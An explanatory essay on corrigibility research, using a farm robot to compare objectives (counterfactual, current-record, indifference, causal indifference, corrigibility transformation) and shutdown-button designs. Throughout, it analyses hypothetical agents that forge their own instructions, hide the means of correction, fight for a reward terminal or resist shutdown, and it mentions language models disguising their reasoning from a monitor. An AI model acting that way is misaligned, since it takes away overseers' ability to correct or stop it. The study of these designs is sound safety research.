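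Even counterfactually equivalent environments can give an agent different counterfactual objectives, as Armstrong also notes. Suppose the farm's owner writes a slip only if the robot waits, and waiting is the default. One modeller puts the owner's inclination into the environment at the start of the day, and another leaves it to chance at noon. Any number of robots sharing a day would see the same things in both models. But under the construction that makes a process uninfluenceable, the robot learns only about the environment, and the second model's environment contains nothing to learn. In the second model, a robot that has read "wheat" still scores the field by 0.3u_wheat + 0.7u_barley. It gains nothing by waiting, so it plants wheat at once, which scores 3, instead of following the plan that scores 5.3 in the first model. The designer can avoid this by moving the noise into the initial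 state before applying the construction.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that the gap these examples illustrate is normal, though the examples might look contrived. The three levels of its hierarchy, described earlier, are what happens, what happens under interventions, and what would have happened. Counterfactuals collapse to interventions, relative to a given causal model, if every model of the same variables with the same interventional probabilities also has the same counterfactual probabilities. Interventions never collapse to observations, because for every model there is another that matches all its observational probabilities but not all its interventional ones. The **causal hierarchy theorem** states that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth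 distribution has probability 0 of being in that set.

The proof that counterfactuals almost never collapse starts with two settings of the noise that give some variable different values under an intervention. It then swaps those two values with a small probability. The swap changes which value goes with which noise setting but leaves the interventional frequencies the same. The flipped coin is an extreme version of such a swap.

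A medical example from the same work has different answers at all three levels. Among patients whose doctors chose to give them a drug, 74 per cent survived, compared with 32 per cent of the others. But only 25 per cent would survive if everyone received the drug, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The doctors gave it mostly to people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps those people but harms everyone else. According to the model's equations, about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug.

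No trial could confirm that figure. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) explains that researchers can't go back to people who have taken a drug and see how they would have behaved without it. But the data limit the answer. A trial would show that 25 per cent of all patients survive if treated, and hospital records show that 21.5 per cent of all patients were treated and survived. So 3.5 per cent of all patients went untreated but would have survived with the drug. Untreated patients who died make up 48.3 per cent of the total, so the drug could have saved at most 3.5/48.3, or about 7 per cent, of them. Without the equations, any figure from 0 to 7 per cent is possible.

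The theorem concerns typical models, but designers often build atypical ones. If one variable copies another, for example, interventions determine every counterfactual. The farm's forged slip is similar because it always has "wheat" on it, so there is only one way to pair it with the slip the owner would have written. The theorem rules out getting counterfactual knowledge from interventional data alone. Additional assumptions can make it possible, and much of causal inference concerns which ones are enough.

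### Payoffs that make the pairing irrelevant

An agent needs only the counterfactuals that affect its expected utility. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) work out when it can do without knowing how outcomes under different decisions are paired. They study losses that depend on what would have happened under every available decision, not just the one taken. Under strong ignorability, which holds, for instance, when an experimenter assigns decisions at random, experimental data identify the expected loss if and only if the loss is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of a single decision.

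One example is a judge who can release, supervise or detain someone awaiting trial. Suppose the judge wants to avoid needless harshness, such as detaining a person who would have committed no crime if released. That loss depends on one hypothetical outcome, so data from many cases can identify its average. Suppose instead that the loss includes an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime they would not have committed under supervision. This loss depends on two outcomes for the same person, and no amount of data on releases and supervision can identify its average.

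In the counterfactual objective, the utility u_r(s) is additive only if it equals f(s) + g(r), with one term for the outcome and another for the word. Every word then ranks the outcomes in the same way, so the robot has no reason to care which word is on the slip. On the farm, matching crops are worth 10 and 4 and mismatches are worth nothing. Additivity would require the two matches to have the same total value as the two mismatches, but the totals are 14 and 0. The same difference of 14 appears in the value of asking the breakfast question, which is 1.6 + 14w, where w is the probability that both words are "wheat". By the theorem, the pairing therefore matters in exactly the situations for which the counterfactual objective was designed, apart from special cases such as independence.

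### What an experiment can sample

Some pairs that look unobservable can be produced by a clever experiment. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) completely characterises the counterfactual statements whose probabilities can be inferred from experiments. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) discusses realizability, a concept from Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025). A counterfactual distribution is realizable if the available physical operations can produce samples from it, including the dependence between values for the same person or day.

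On the farm, the experiment depends on whether the robot can expose the owner to one action and the field to another. To find out how well a wheat field would match the owner's undisturbed word, the robot can plant wheat out of the owner's sight. The owner then behaves as if the default were in force while the robot carries out its plan in the field, so the robot can record the word and the crop together. This also shows what the field would be worth with a forged slip, without anyone forging one, provided that the forged slip would have no effect on the field.

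Hiding the robot doesn't help with the breakfast question, because the crop depends on what the owner answers when asked, while the score depends on what the same owner would have written without being asked. An experiment would need both versions of one variable on the same day, and realizability is meant to detect this kind of obstacle.

The problem is harder when decisions span many seasons. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines joint distributions over what would happen under several policies, which is the form the counterfactual objective takes when a0 and a are both policies. As in a twin network, these distributions are determined once the modeller specifies all the equations and the noise. But for a robot that has already been changing the farm for ten years, an experiment would need a matching farm with the same owner and the same ten years of chance events.

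### Filling the gap, and what it costs

The least demanding response is to calculate bounds. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) studies what researchers can still learn when their data don't determine a single answer. For the breakfast question, the value of asking is between 1.6 and 5.8. Waiting is worth 5.3, which falls within that range, so the bounds don't determine whether the robot should ask. A cautious designer would make it wait, because waiting is at most 0.5 worse than asking, while asking could be as much as 3.7 worse than waiting.

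Additional observations can tighten the bounds. Suppose, as before, that the price of grain is high on 40 per cent of days, and that the owner writes "wheat" with probability 0.6 on those days and 0.1 on the others. If the breakfast answers follow the same pattern, the written word and the breakfast answer must sometimes agree. On high-price days, both must be "wheat" at least 20 per cent of the time, so asking is worth at least 2. On other days, both must be "barley" at least 80 per cent of the time, so asking is worth at least 3.2. The lower bound therefore rises from 1.6 to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3.2 = 2.72, while the upper bound remains 5.8. Observing the price also distinguishes the owner from a wheel, whose results would not vary with the price.

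A stronger response is to assume monotonicity, which means an action can push an outcome in only one direction. Suppose asking the owner early never turns "wheat" into "barley". Since "wheat" is equally common either way, asking early never turns "barley" into "wheat" either, so the two words always agree and asking is worth 5.8. In the chess game, the same assumption selects the same-coin model. Koch and Imai prove that monotonicity makes every counterfactual loss additive when outcomes have only two values.

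The assumption has to come from outside the data. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) makes this explicit in a method for choosing which experiments to pay for.

One item on its list is the chance that a given person would develop diabetes with one level of physical activity but not with the other. No trial can measure this chance, but a researcher can assume on other grounds that it is zero, which amounts to assuming monotonicity. The method assigns a cost to that assumption, just as it does to a trial.

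For variables with many possible values, modellers often assume Gumbel-max noise. Each possible word r gets a random number G_r from a Gumbel distribution, drawn once for the day and shared by all plans. Under plan a, the owner writes the word with the largest value of

log P(R_a = r) + G_r

The Gumbel distribution makes each word win with exactly its assigned probability, so the model always fits the interventional data. The model also determines every pairing. If two plans give the words the same probabilities, the same word wins under both. This again makes asking worth 5.8 and selects the same-coin model, but only because the pairing is assumed.

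*Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Gumbel noise for a robot that crosses a grid while avoiding fire. It approximates the counterfactuals by rejection sampling, which draws noise at random and keeps only the draws that fit what happened. It then averages the counterfactual paths over many observed ones and compares them with paths simulated directly under the intervention. The two distributions are indistinguishable, which is good evidence that the sampling works. The result doesn't support Gumbel noise over other noise models, because any model with the correct interventional probabilities, including the flipped coin, would pass the same test.

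Knowledge of the mechanism is the most convincing remedy. Most people would reject the flipped-coin model without playing the game, because they know roughly how coins work and see nothing connecting the agent's choice to the toss. A designer can strengthen this knowledge by tossing the coin before the agent chooses and keeping the result covered. If a computer generates the toss from a stored seed, someone can run the game twice with the same seed, once with inverting and once without, and compare the results.

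A person has no stored seed, so a designer needs a theory of how the owner decides to say what the owner would have written. The theory has to be right about individual days as well as averages. The designer can avoid needing such a theory by using a word that already exists when the robot makes its plan, such as the one on the old slip in the drawer.

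## What if the agent uses the utility function in force now, or is made indifferent to changes?

The current-record objective, E[u_{r0}(S_a)], uses the old slip, which has "wheat" on it. That slip is already in the drawer when the robot makes its plan, so nobody has to estimate what the owner would have written. The table shows how four plans score by the old slip and by the noon slip that the owner would write if left alone.

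| Plan | By the old slip | By the owner's noon slip |
|---|---|---|
| Plant wheat at once | 10 | 3 |
| Plant barley at once | 0 | 2.8 |
| Wait, then plant what the noon slip names | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Forge "wheat", plant wheat | 9 | 2 |

The robot plants wheat at once and gives itself a score of 10. It has no reason to forge the noon slip, because the slip no longer affects its score, but it also has no reason to read it. Its plan averages only 3 when scored by what the owner says at noon.

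How much this matters depends on how often the owner's instructions change. If the probability of "wheat" is above the earlier threshold of 0.875, following the old slip would also be the best plan as judged by the owner's noon word, but at 0.3 the old slip is a poor guide.

### Planning for a later self that obeys a new slip

Everitt and colleagues trace the current-record objective to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward. His solution was to have such a program score simulated futures with its current function. But if the function changes, the program's later actions will follow the new one. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, an agent could spend several moves pushing rocks into the goal area, have its function corrected, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds.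 Such behaviour is called time-inconsistent.

The farm example needs a second decision to show this. Suppose frost keeps the ground hard until noon, so the robot loses nothing by waiting. At noon it will plant whatever the slip in force names. In the morning it can leave the desk alone or hide the owner's pencil. Hiding the pencil lowers the robot's utility by 1 and keeps the old slip in force. The robot's morning choice depends on what it assumes about noon.

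A robot that predicts its own obedience expects to plant wheat on only three days in ten if it leaves the desk alone, which is worth 3 by the old slip. Hiding the pencil is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot hides it. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of agent TI-considering because it takes time-inconsistency into account.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if today's utility function will govern all its later actions. In the morning, this robot assumes that it will plant wheat at noon whatever happens. On that assumption, leaving the desk alone is worth 10 and hiding the pencil is worth 9, so it leaves the desk alone. At noon, it reads the new slip and obeys it. Judged by what the owner says at noon, this robot averages 5.8, while the robot that hides the pencil averages 2.

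The difference is one missing arrow. With A1 for the morning action, R2 for the noon slip, A2 for the planting and S3 for the crop:

```
TI-considering     A1 --> R2 --> A2 --> S3 --> U3 <-- r0

TI-ignoring        A1 --> R2     A2 --> S3 --> U3 <-- r0
```

Both versions score the crop by r0, which was settled before the robot acted. In the upper graph the robot can still use R2 to steer its later self. In the lower graph no path leads from R2 to the score.

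Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions like those for the hidden-goal objective. The slip must be private (it affects the field only through the robot) and uninformative about how the field will behave. Utility must also depend only on states, so u_wheat gives the same field the same score whichever slip is in force.

Under all three assumptions, a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence the record is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it at all, and this result requires only that the record is private and that utility depends on states. The remaining assumption is unnecessary because the agent plans as though it will never see a later record, so it doesn't expect to learn anything from one.

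The assumptions can easily fail. If other agents can inspect a machine's utility function, the machine might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Similarly, a seed merchant who pays for slips with "wheat" on them would give the robot a reason to care what its slip says. If the old slip read "plant wheat, and keep this slip on top", the score would depend on the slip itself, so even the TI-ignoring robot would have a reason to protect it.

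In the gridworld, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, the TI-considering agent walks around the user, leaves the two weights alone and gathers rocks for the whole game. The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor touches the weights, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as intended. It helps that the user's square is directly below the agent's starting square, with a wall on the right. If the user stood in a far corner, the correction would have to wait until the agent happened to pass, since the agent has no reason to make a detour to be corrected.

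Everitt and colleagues think the choice between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let people change it. The training method may also determine the kind of agent by default. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best action will follow, which may make its agents TI-ignoring. SARSA, a related method, learns from the action that actually follows, and some variants may be naturally TI-considering.

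An agent that ignores future changes also doesn't prepare for them. Suppose the robot must fetch seed before noon, and bringing both kinds lowers its score by 0.5. The TI-ignoring robot brings only wheat. If the noon slip names barley, the robot is willing to obey but has none to plant. Its average score, judged by the owner's word, drops from 5.8 to 3. A robot with the counterfactual objective would bring both kinds and average 5.3. Everitt and colleagues count such preparation as an advantage of uninfluenceable learning, and suggest that it may also make an agent more careful about side effects.

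### Paying the agent for the change

Indifference methods leave the agent aware that its utility function may change, but adjust its score so that it is indifferent to the change. The philosopher Elliott Thornley published a theorem in 2024 that shows why designers want this indifference to be exact. Suppose an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or prevent anyone from pressing it. In Thorstad's account of the theorem, the agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers the prospect it predicts with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it prefers the prospect with the button pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about the resulting prospects, not about whether it manipulated the button to get them. Thorstad points out that some responses reject this last assumption.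 If an agent satisfies it, the designer has to make the two prospects equally good to the agent to keep it from manipulating the button.

Compensation does this with a payment. Let V_old be the most that the agent could expect under its old function from the moment of the change, and V_new what it does expect under the new one. When the change comes, the agent receives

C = V_old − V_new

On the frosty morning, with both kinds of seed in the barn, a robot whose slip changes to "barley" expects 4 from the new function and could have expected 10 from the old one. It receives 6 to make up the difference, for a total of 10. If the slip names wheat again, it receives nothing extra and still has 10. Hiding the pencil would leave it with 9, so it doesn't hide it. What it plants can't change the amount it has already received, so it plants barley when the slip says barley.

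Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, in general, the agent acts optimally for the old utility function before the change and for the new one afterwards. At the concert venue, the change would come between the robot's work at the door and its work at the bar. Compensation cancels whatever the robot would have gained at the bar by handing out extra wristbands, so it gives them only to people who look old enough and later serves whoever is wearing one.

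The arrangement isn't stable, however, because the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the payment from its own code. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than V_new, so that the agent keeps a small share of what it earns under the new function. If the farm robot keeps 1 per cent, it ends up with 10.04 on barley days and 10.1 on wheat days. This again gives it a motive to forge "wheat", but forging would gain it only 0.042 on average, far less than the penalty of 1.

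Carey finds a worse problem in his example of a possibly faulty machine that must obey a shutdown instruction at one particular point. If it shuts down, it receives the utility it would have expected from carrying on from that point. If avoiding the point would lower the machine's expected utility even slightly, it goes there, and people can switch it off. If avoiding the point would raise its expected utility slightly, it takes the other route, and in this example no instructions from the person can then make the machine worth having. Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small loss, because the machine might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. The same reasoning applies to a machine that could remove its shutdown components or build another machine without them.

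One could instead set the payment equal to what the machine would get by avoiding shutdown. The machine would then be indifferent, so its choice would be undefined. A rule that it should follow the person's advice whenever it is indifferent would settle the choice. But Carey objects that this rule would apply whenever the machine's actions could affect the probability of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

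Compensation also gives the agent no reason to keep the signal working. If the owner's pencil is blunt and sharpening it would lower the robot's utility by 0.1, the compensated robot leaves it blunt. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a forum post, describes an indifferent AI system that ignores a hand moving towards its button, switches off when somebody presses the button, and doesn't avoid standing on a button left on the floor.

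### Scoring only the days the agent can't affect

The "causal counterfactual" of Armstrong and O'Rourke is the staff's random ID check from the concert venue, stated in general terms. Let X be a signal that the agent might be able to influence, such as a stop lamp. The designer wants the agent to follow u_1 when the lamp is lit and u_0 when it is dark. The designer picks two further events, Y1 and Y0, and pays the agent

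U = 1[Y1] u_1(S) + 1[Y0] u_0(S)

where 1[Y] is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The construction requires that:

- The agent can't change the probability of Y1 or Y0.
- After any history, Y1 is no more probable than the lowest probability to which the agent could reduce the signal, and Y0 is no more probable than the lowest probability to which it could reduce the signal's absence.
- Y1 is independent of the score under u_1, and Y0 of the score under u_0.
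- No history rules out both events.

If the lamp is certain to stay dark whatever the agent does, the signal's lowest probability is 0, so Y1 also has probability 0. Y0 must still be possible, so only u_0 can affect the agent's choice. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, if the lamp is certain to be lit, the agent does what is best under u_1.

To apply this to shutdown, let a sealed random device light the lamp on 1 per cent of days (Y1) and hold it dark on another 1 per cent (Y0), whatever anyone does. On the remaining 98 per cent, people control the lamp and the robot scores nothing. If people light it on a fifth of those days, the robot sees it lit on 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 20.6 per cent of all days. When the robot sees the lamp lit, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the device lit it and the robot's behaviour counts. Stopping is the right response in all those cases, so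 the robot stops whenever the lamp is lit. It gains nothing by persuading people to use the lamp or leave it alone, because it scores nothing on the days they control.

For a goal change, u_1 would be the new utility function instead of a preference for stopping. In either case, the robot plans in the morning as though the device's two settings were the only possibilities and equally likely. Unlike the compensated robot, it therefore has a reason to prepare for both.

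However, the robot must not be able to reach the device or see inside it. If the robot could cut the lamp's wire, the lowest probability of the signal would be 0 while the probability of Y1 would still be 1 per cent, and the second condition would fail. If the robot could see that neither event had happened, every action would score 0 and it would have no reason to obey the lamp or do any work. Much of the problem is therefore building a signal that a capable machine cannot block, even on one day in a hundred.

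A simpler construction produces what Armstrong and O'Rourke call effective disbelief. The agent gets a constant total reward whenever some event Z happens, and it can't affect the probability of Z. Its expected reward is that constant times P(Z), plus P(not Z) times the reward it expects if Z doesn't happen. Only the last factor depends on its plan, so it acts as if Z were impossible. For example, an agent whose total reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds.

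For a stop button, Z could be the event that a random device leaves the button connected, which happens on all but a few days. The robot then plans for the days when the button is disconnected, so it has no reason to guard it. But it also does not prepare for being stopped. It may leave a pump running, expecting to be back in ten minutes, and flood the field when somebody presses the button.

### One diagram for learning, another for planning

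Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* builds the false assumption into the agent's model and leaves its rewards alone. The learning diagram describes what really happens, including how the agent stores its observations and learns from them to predict its surroundings. The planning diagram uses those predictions but deliberately changes some of the arrows. The agent works out the best action in the planning diagram and carries it out in the real world. On the frosty farm, without the nodes for learning:

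```
learning diagram                   planning diagram

  A1 --> R2 ..> A2                   A1 --> R2      A2
  |             |                    |              |
  v             v                    v              v
  S2 ---------> S3                   S2 ----------> S3 --> U3 <-- r0
```

The planning diagram is the TI-ignoring version of the current-record objective. The robot still predicts that hiding the pencil would keep the old slip in force, but in this diagram the slip has no effect on anything else.

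Holtman's example is a machine with an input terminal through which people can send it a new reward function. At the start, it gets a reward of 1 for each paperclip it makes. One available action makes 10 paperclips. Another types in a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 for doing nothing in particular. A machine that plans with the true diagram types in the new function, and would fight people for the terminal even if it had only a 1 per cent chance of winning. A machine that plans with the altered diagram scores every future step with the current function. Typing in the new function makes no paperclips and therefore gets no reward, so the machine makes paperclips.

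Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a node if replacing that node's probability distribution with any other leaves the expected utility of the planning diagram unchanged. A designer can check this on the diagram with the path test for control incentives. The agent acts exactly like one that Holtman had earlier built with a compensating term in its reward function, but the diagrams make it much easier to see why the design works.

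His stop button uses the same method. The learning diagram has a mode, "go" or "stop", and in the "stop" mode the machine does nothing. The planning diagram leaves out the mode, so the machine predicts that people may press the button but not that this will prevent it from acting.

A sceptic might say that a sufficiently intelligent machine would notice that the button obstructs its goal and remove it. Holtman replies that this confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning diagram has the paperclip goal, and the button doesn't obstruct that goal in that diagram. This is a good answer for a machine built to his specification, but it doesn't cover a trained system that has learned what the button does.

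Holtman also describes ways in which a machine that meets the specification could fail:

- It may want the terminal's parts. Indifference to the signal doesn't extend to the metal, which could become spare parts or paperclips. He suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a cheaper supply of scrap nearby.
- It may want control of the button for some other reason. If threatening people would make them produce paperclips, the threat works better once they can't reach the button. People must then win the race to press it. As a partial safeguard, another mechanism stops the machine when its expected utility exceeds a set limit, which a plan for successful coercion might trigger.
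- It plans around people who don't exist. The people in the planning diagram have a terminal that does nothing. In simulations of a similar design they ended up attacking the machine, with counter-intuitive effects on what the real machine did.

### Setting the instruction or the wish

A planner can also consider both possible instructions instead of ignoring them. *Human Control* (2023) gives an algorithm called causal indifference. Let H be the person's instruction, with H = 1 for "carry on" and H = 0 for "shut down". The agent picks the policy that maximises

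E[u_work | do(H = 1)] + E[u_stop | do(H = 0)]

Here u_stop subtracts a penalty k if the agent hasn't shut down. Because each term sets the instruction from outside, the agent gains nothing by influencing what the person says. But it has a reason to stay able to obey, since otherwise it would incur the penalty in the second term.

The farm version of this gives half the weight to do(R = wheat), scored by u_wheat, and half to do(R = barley), scored by u_barley. Waiting scores (9.5 + 3.5)/2 = 6.5. Planting wheat at once scores 5, and forging "wheat" and then planting it scores 4, because the forgery has no effect on the slip under these interventions. The robot therefore waits, reads and obeys, which averages 5.3 when scored by the owner's real noon slip.

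However, it does so with the wrong odds. The designer weighted the two crops equally, but the owner writes "wheat" only three days in ten. If the seed merchant offers a bet that wins 5 on wheat and loses 4 on barley, the robot values it at +0.5 and accepts, but loses 1.3 on average. The designer could set the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, but would have to revise them whenever the owner's habits changed. If the weights instead followed the robot's own influence on the owner, the robot would again have a reason to use that influence.

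*Human Control* proves that, for a large enough k, causal indifference produces an agent that people can reliably shut down, provided that some obedient policy exists and the optimisation ensures that two conditions hold. The person must stay well enough informed to ask for a shutdown when it would help, and the shutdown must do no harm on average. These conditions are strong, and an appendix gives an example in which the method fails. Utility indifference needs a similar assumption about the person and a stronger one about the agent's ability to obey.

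Where the designer intervenes also matters. People first wish to stop the machine, then press a button, and the press sends a signal. *Stop button*, a forum post, proposes intervening on the wish. Let B be the event that the button gets pressed and the machine shuts down, and let V be whatever utility the machine had before. The score is the sum of two terms: B, with the wish set from outside so that people want to press the button, and V, with the wish set from outside so that they don't.

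Suppose the wire from the button fails one time in five, mending it carries a penalty of 0.1, and B is worth 10. Mending the wire raises the first term from 8 to 10, so the machine mends it. If the designer instead intervened on the signal at the far end of the wire, the machine would gain nothing from the repair. In both designs, the machine has a reason to maintain whatever lies between the intervention and the shutdown, but no reason to influence anything before the intervention.

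The post admits several flaws. The machine would watch people closely for any sign that they wanted to press the button, so that it could press the button for them. It would try to keep people alive because the dead can't express a wish, but their lives might be terrible. The prospect of being stopped wouldn't make it behave better, because in each term people's wishes are already fixed. And if it had set other machines to work, it would have no reason to connect them to the button.

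A commenter imagines a machine preparing to kill everyone. When people see this and want to stop it, the machine locks the doors, reasoning that their wish has ordinary causes and isn't the outside intervention that its score refers to. The author replies that if people already want to press the button, setting their wish to "press" changes nothing, so locked doors lower the first term as they would in any other case. In the proposed training, a simulation runs the machine's current policy, sets people's wish partway through, and rewards the machine for letting them succeed.

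The reply meets the objection for a machine that really maximises the stated score. It's less convincing for a machine that has only been trained on such simulations, because outside training nobody sets people's wishes by intervention. The commenter also points out that the machine could satisfy both terms by building a copy with no button and pressing its own. The post had set aside control over such copies as a separate problem. A later post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, proposes rewarding the machine for a causal connection that starts from people's choice, rather than for outcomes.

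### Predicting the score of a refusal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts with an agent on a small grid. To reach its target, the agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. An ordinary agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent detours to press the button. If the designer rewards acceptance, it loops back over the tile to trigger more requests.

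Hudson's transformation first lets the agent refuse updates at no cost, so that it has no use for the button. It then scores each action once, when the agent chooses it, by the value that the original goal would predict if the agent refused all updates. An agent that accepts them gets the same predicted value plus a small bonus δ. On the frosty farm, with the old slip in force:

| Morning choice | Original score | Transformed score |
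|---|---|---|
| Leave the pencil, refuse a new slip | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the pencil, accept a new slip | 3 | 10 + δ |
| Hide the pencil, refuse a new slip | 9 | 9 |
| Hide the pencil, accept a new slip | 9 | 9 + δ |

The robot leaves the pencil and accepts the slip. It doesn't need to believe anything false about what will happen at noon, because its score is explicitly defined in terms of a refusal that the robot doesn't make. Hudson sees this as an advantage over earlier methods, including one of Holtman's, which work only if the agent's model leaves out the agent itself or the shutdown signal.

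Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that doesn't value its own survival for its own sake, and that until the first request arrives, the agent performs as well by the original goal as before. In gridworld experiments, standard training led agents to resist updates, and the transformation prevented this. Hudson applied the idea to language models only through the prompt, and they became much less likely to disguise their written reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. This is encouraging, but a prompt doesn't give a model the transformed goal, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the instruction than about the theorem.

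The transformation doesn't remove Carey's difficulty. Hudson notes that it doesn't discourage an agent from blocking an update when doing so loses it no utility, and recommends ensuring that disrupting the channel loses the agent at least a little. If hiding the pencil gained the robot 0.1 because it could use the pencil to wedge a gate, the transformed robot would hide it. The goal would still be corrigible by Hudson's definition, since the robot would hide the pencil to use it as a wedge and not to keep the old slip, but the owner would be left without a pencil. The robot also wouldn't fetch barley seed in case the slip changed.

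Thornley's own 2025 proposal is that agents should compare only histories of the same length, so that they never give anything up to lengthen a history by avoiding shutdown. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance, and that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

### The four objectives on the farm

In the original planting example, the ground isn't frozen and the robot picks one plan in the morning. Each objective's value below is calculated by its own measure, so the current-record objective's score of 10 doesn't mean it is best for the owner. The hidden-goal value assumes an untouched slip that is right 90 per cent of the time.

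| Objective | Best plan | Value | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Forge "wheat", plant wheat | 9 | The robot writes its own instruction |
| Counterfactual | Wait, then plant what the slip names | 5.3 | The default policy is badly chosen, or the robot misjudges what the owner would have written and discounts a sound correction |
| Current-record | Plant wheat at once | 10 | The old slip is out of date (the plan averages 3 by the noon slip), and a robot that predicts its own later obedience may protect it |
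| Hidden-goal | Wait, then plant what the slip names | 4.72 | The designer gives the robot the wrong reliability for the slip, or the robot presses the owner for a better answer |

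## What happens when others change the utility function or predict the agent?

The four objectives differ in which word they use to score the field, but all of them assign 10 to a matching field of wheat and 4 to a matching field of barley. The owner can also change these values. Whether the robot responds depends on whether it learns of the change before it settles on a plan, which the graphs so far can't show.

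### A node for every function

Hammond and colleagues give every node in the graph an extra parent, which they call a mechanism variable. Its value is the function or probability distribution that governs the node. On the farm, M_R contains the owner's 0.3 chance of writing "wheat", M_S contains the way a plan turns into a field, and M_U contains the payoffs of 10 and 4. The mechanism behind the action is the robot's decision rule, Π, which specifies what the robot does given whatever it has observed. For a robot that plants at once and can't touch the slip, the graph is:

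```
   Π <----+------+-----------+
   |      |      |           |
   |     M_S    M_U         M_R
   |      |      |           |
   v      v      v           v
   A ---> S ---> U <-------- R
```

The arrows into Π mean that the robot might choose a different rule if the odds, the field or the payoffs were different. Causal modellers usually assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in every country, however high its towns are. Agents break this assumption because they choose their rules based on the other mechanisms.

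Arrows between mechanisms can also form loops, which ordinary arrows can't. In one of Hammond and colleagues' examples, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm that sees only the worker's education decides whether to hire. The best rule for each depends on the other's rule. Such a loop can have several solutions, each an equilibrium. A causal question about a game may therefore have to cover them all, for instance whether a change would help the worker in every equilibrium.

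### Doubling the value of barley

Suppose the owner raises the value of a matching barley field from 4 to 8. This replaces the function that determines U but doesn't change the slip. The robot still plants without reading the slip.

| When the owner makes the change | What the robot plants | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Wheat | 3 |
| After the robot has chosen its rule | Wheat | 3 |
| Before the robot chooses, with its knowledge | Barley | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 |

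Hammond and colleagues call a change pre-policy if it comes before the agents choose their rules and post-policy if it comes after. In the graph, a pre-policy change acts on M_U, and the arrow from M_U to Π lets the robot adapt. A post-policy change acts on U directly, so Π does not change. The earlier comparison of setting the number, the record and the function used only post-policy changes, because the robot carried out its plan whatever happened.

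A late change can leave the robot with a plan it would no longer choose. If the owner halved the value of wheat after the robot had chosen, the robot would still plant wheat and earn an average of 1.5, when barley would have earned 2.8. But the timing doesn't always matter. With barley at 8, a robot that can wait and read averages 8.1 by doing so, and it would have waited anyway.

In practice, the difference often depends on how long a change lasts. A robot that learns from past seasons can adapt if the owner doubles the value of barley every season, but not if the owner does so in a single season after the robot's habits have settled.

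### Detecting an agent by changing its payoffs

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose another policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider. An experimenter can test for agency by changing how actions lead to outcomes, or how outcomes yield utility, and seeing whether the decision rule changes.

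In their small example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the ice is slippery, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

| Setting | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
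|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese moved: p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice changed: p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

An experimenter who doesn't know which node is a decision and which is a utility can find out as follows.

1. Draw the arrows. Hold every variable but two constant, including the mechanisms, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow if the other responds. This gives D → X → U. It also gives arrows to the mouse's decision rule from the mechanisms behind X and U, because the rule changes with both p and q.
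2. Test whether the mouse values each variable for its own sake. Hand out cheese by the toss of a coin, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. U has no children to disconnect, so the mouse's response to q passes this test.
3. Test whether the response has a purpose. Carry the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. It then stops responding to the location of the cheese, so it had been responding because of where its choice would lead.
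4. Label the nodes. The arrow from U's mechanism to the decision rule passes both tests, so D is a decision and U is its utility. X is neither.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. They must also break ties in a fixed order, since otherwise a mouse might switch sides even when it gains nothing by switching. The experimenter must be able to set each node to any deterministic function of its parents. Only decisions may have mechanisms that respond in the way described in steps 2 and 3. Each connected group of decisions and utilities must belong to a single agent and contain at least one of each.

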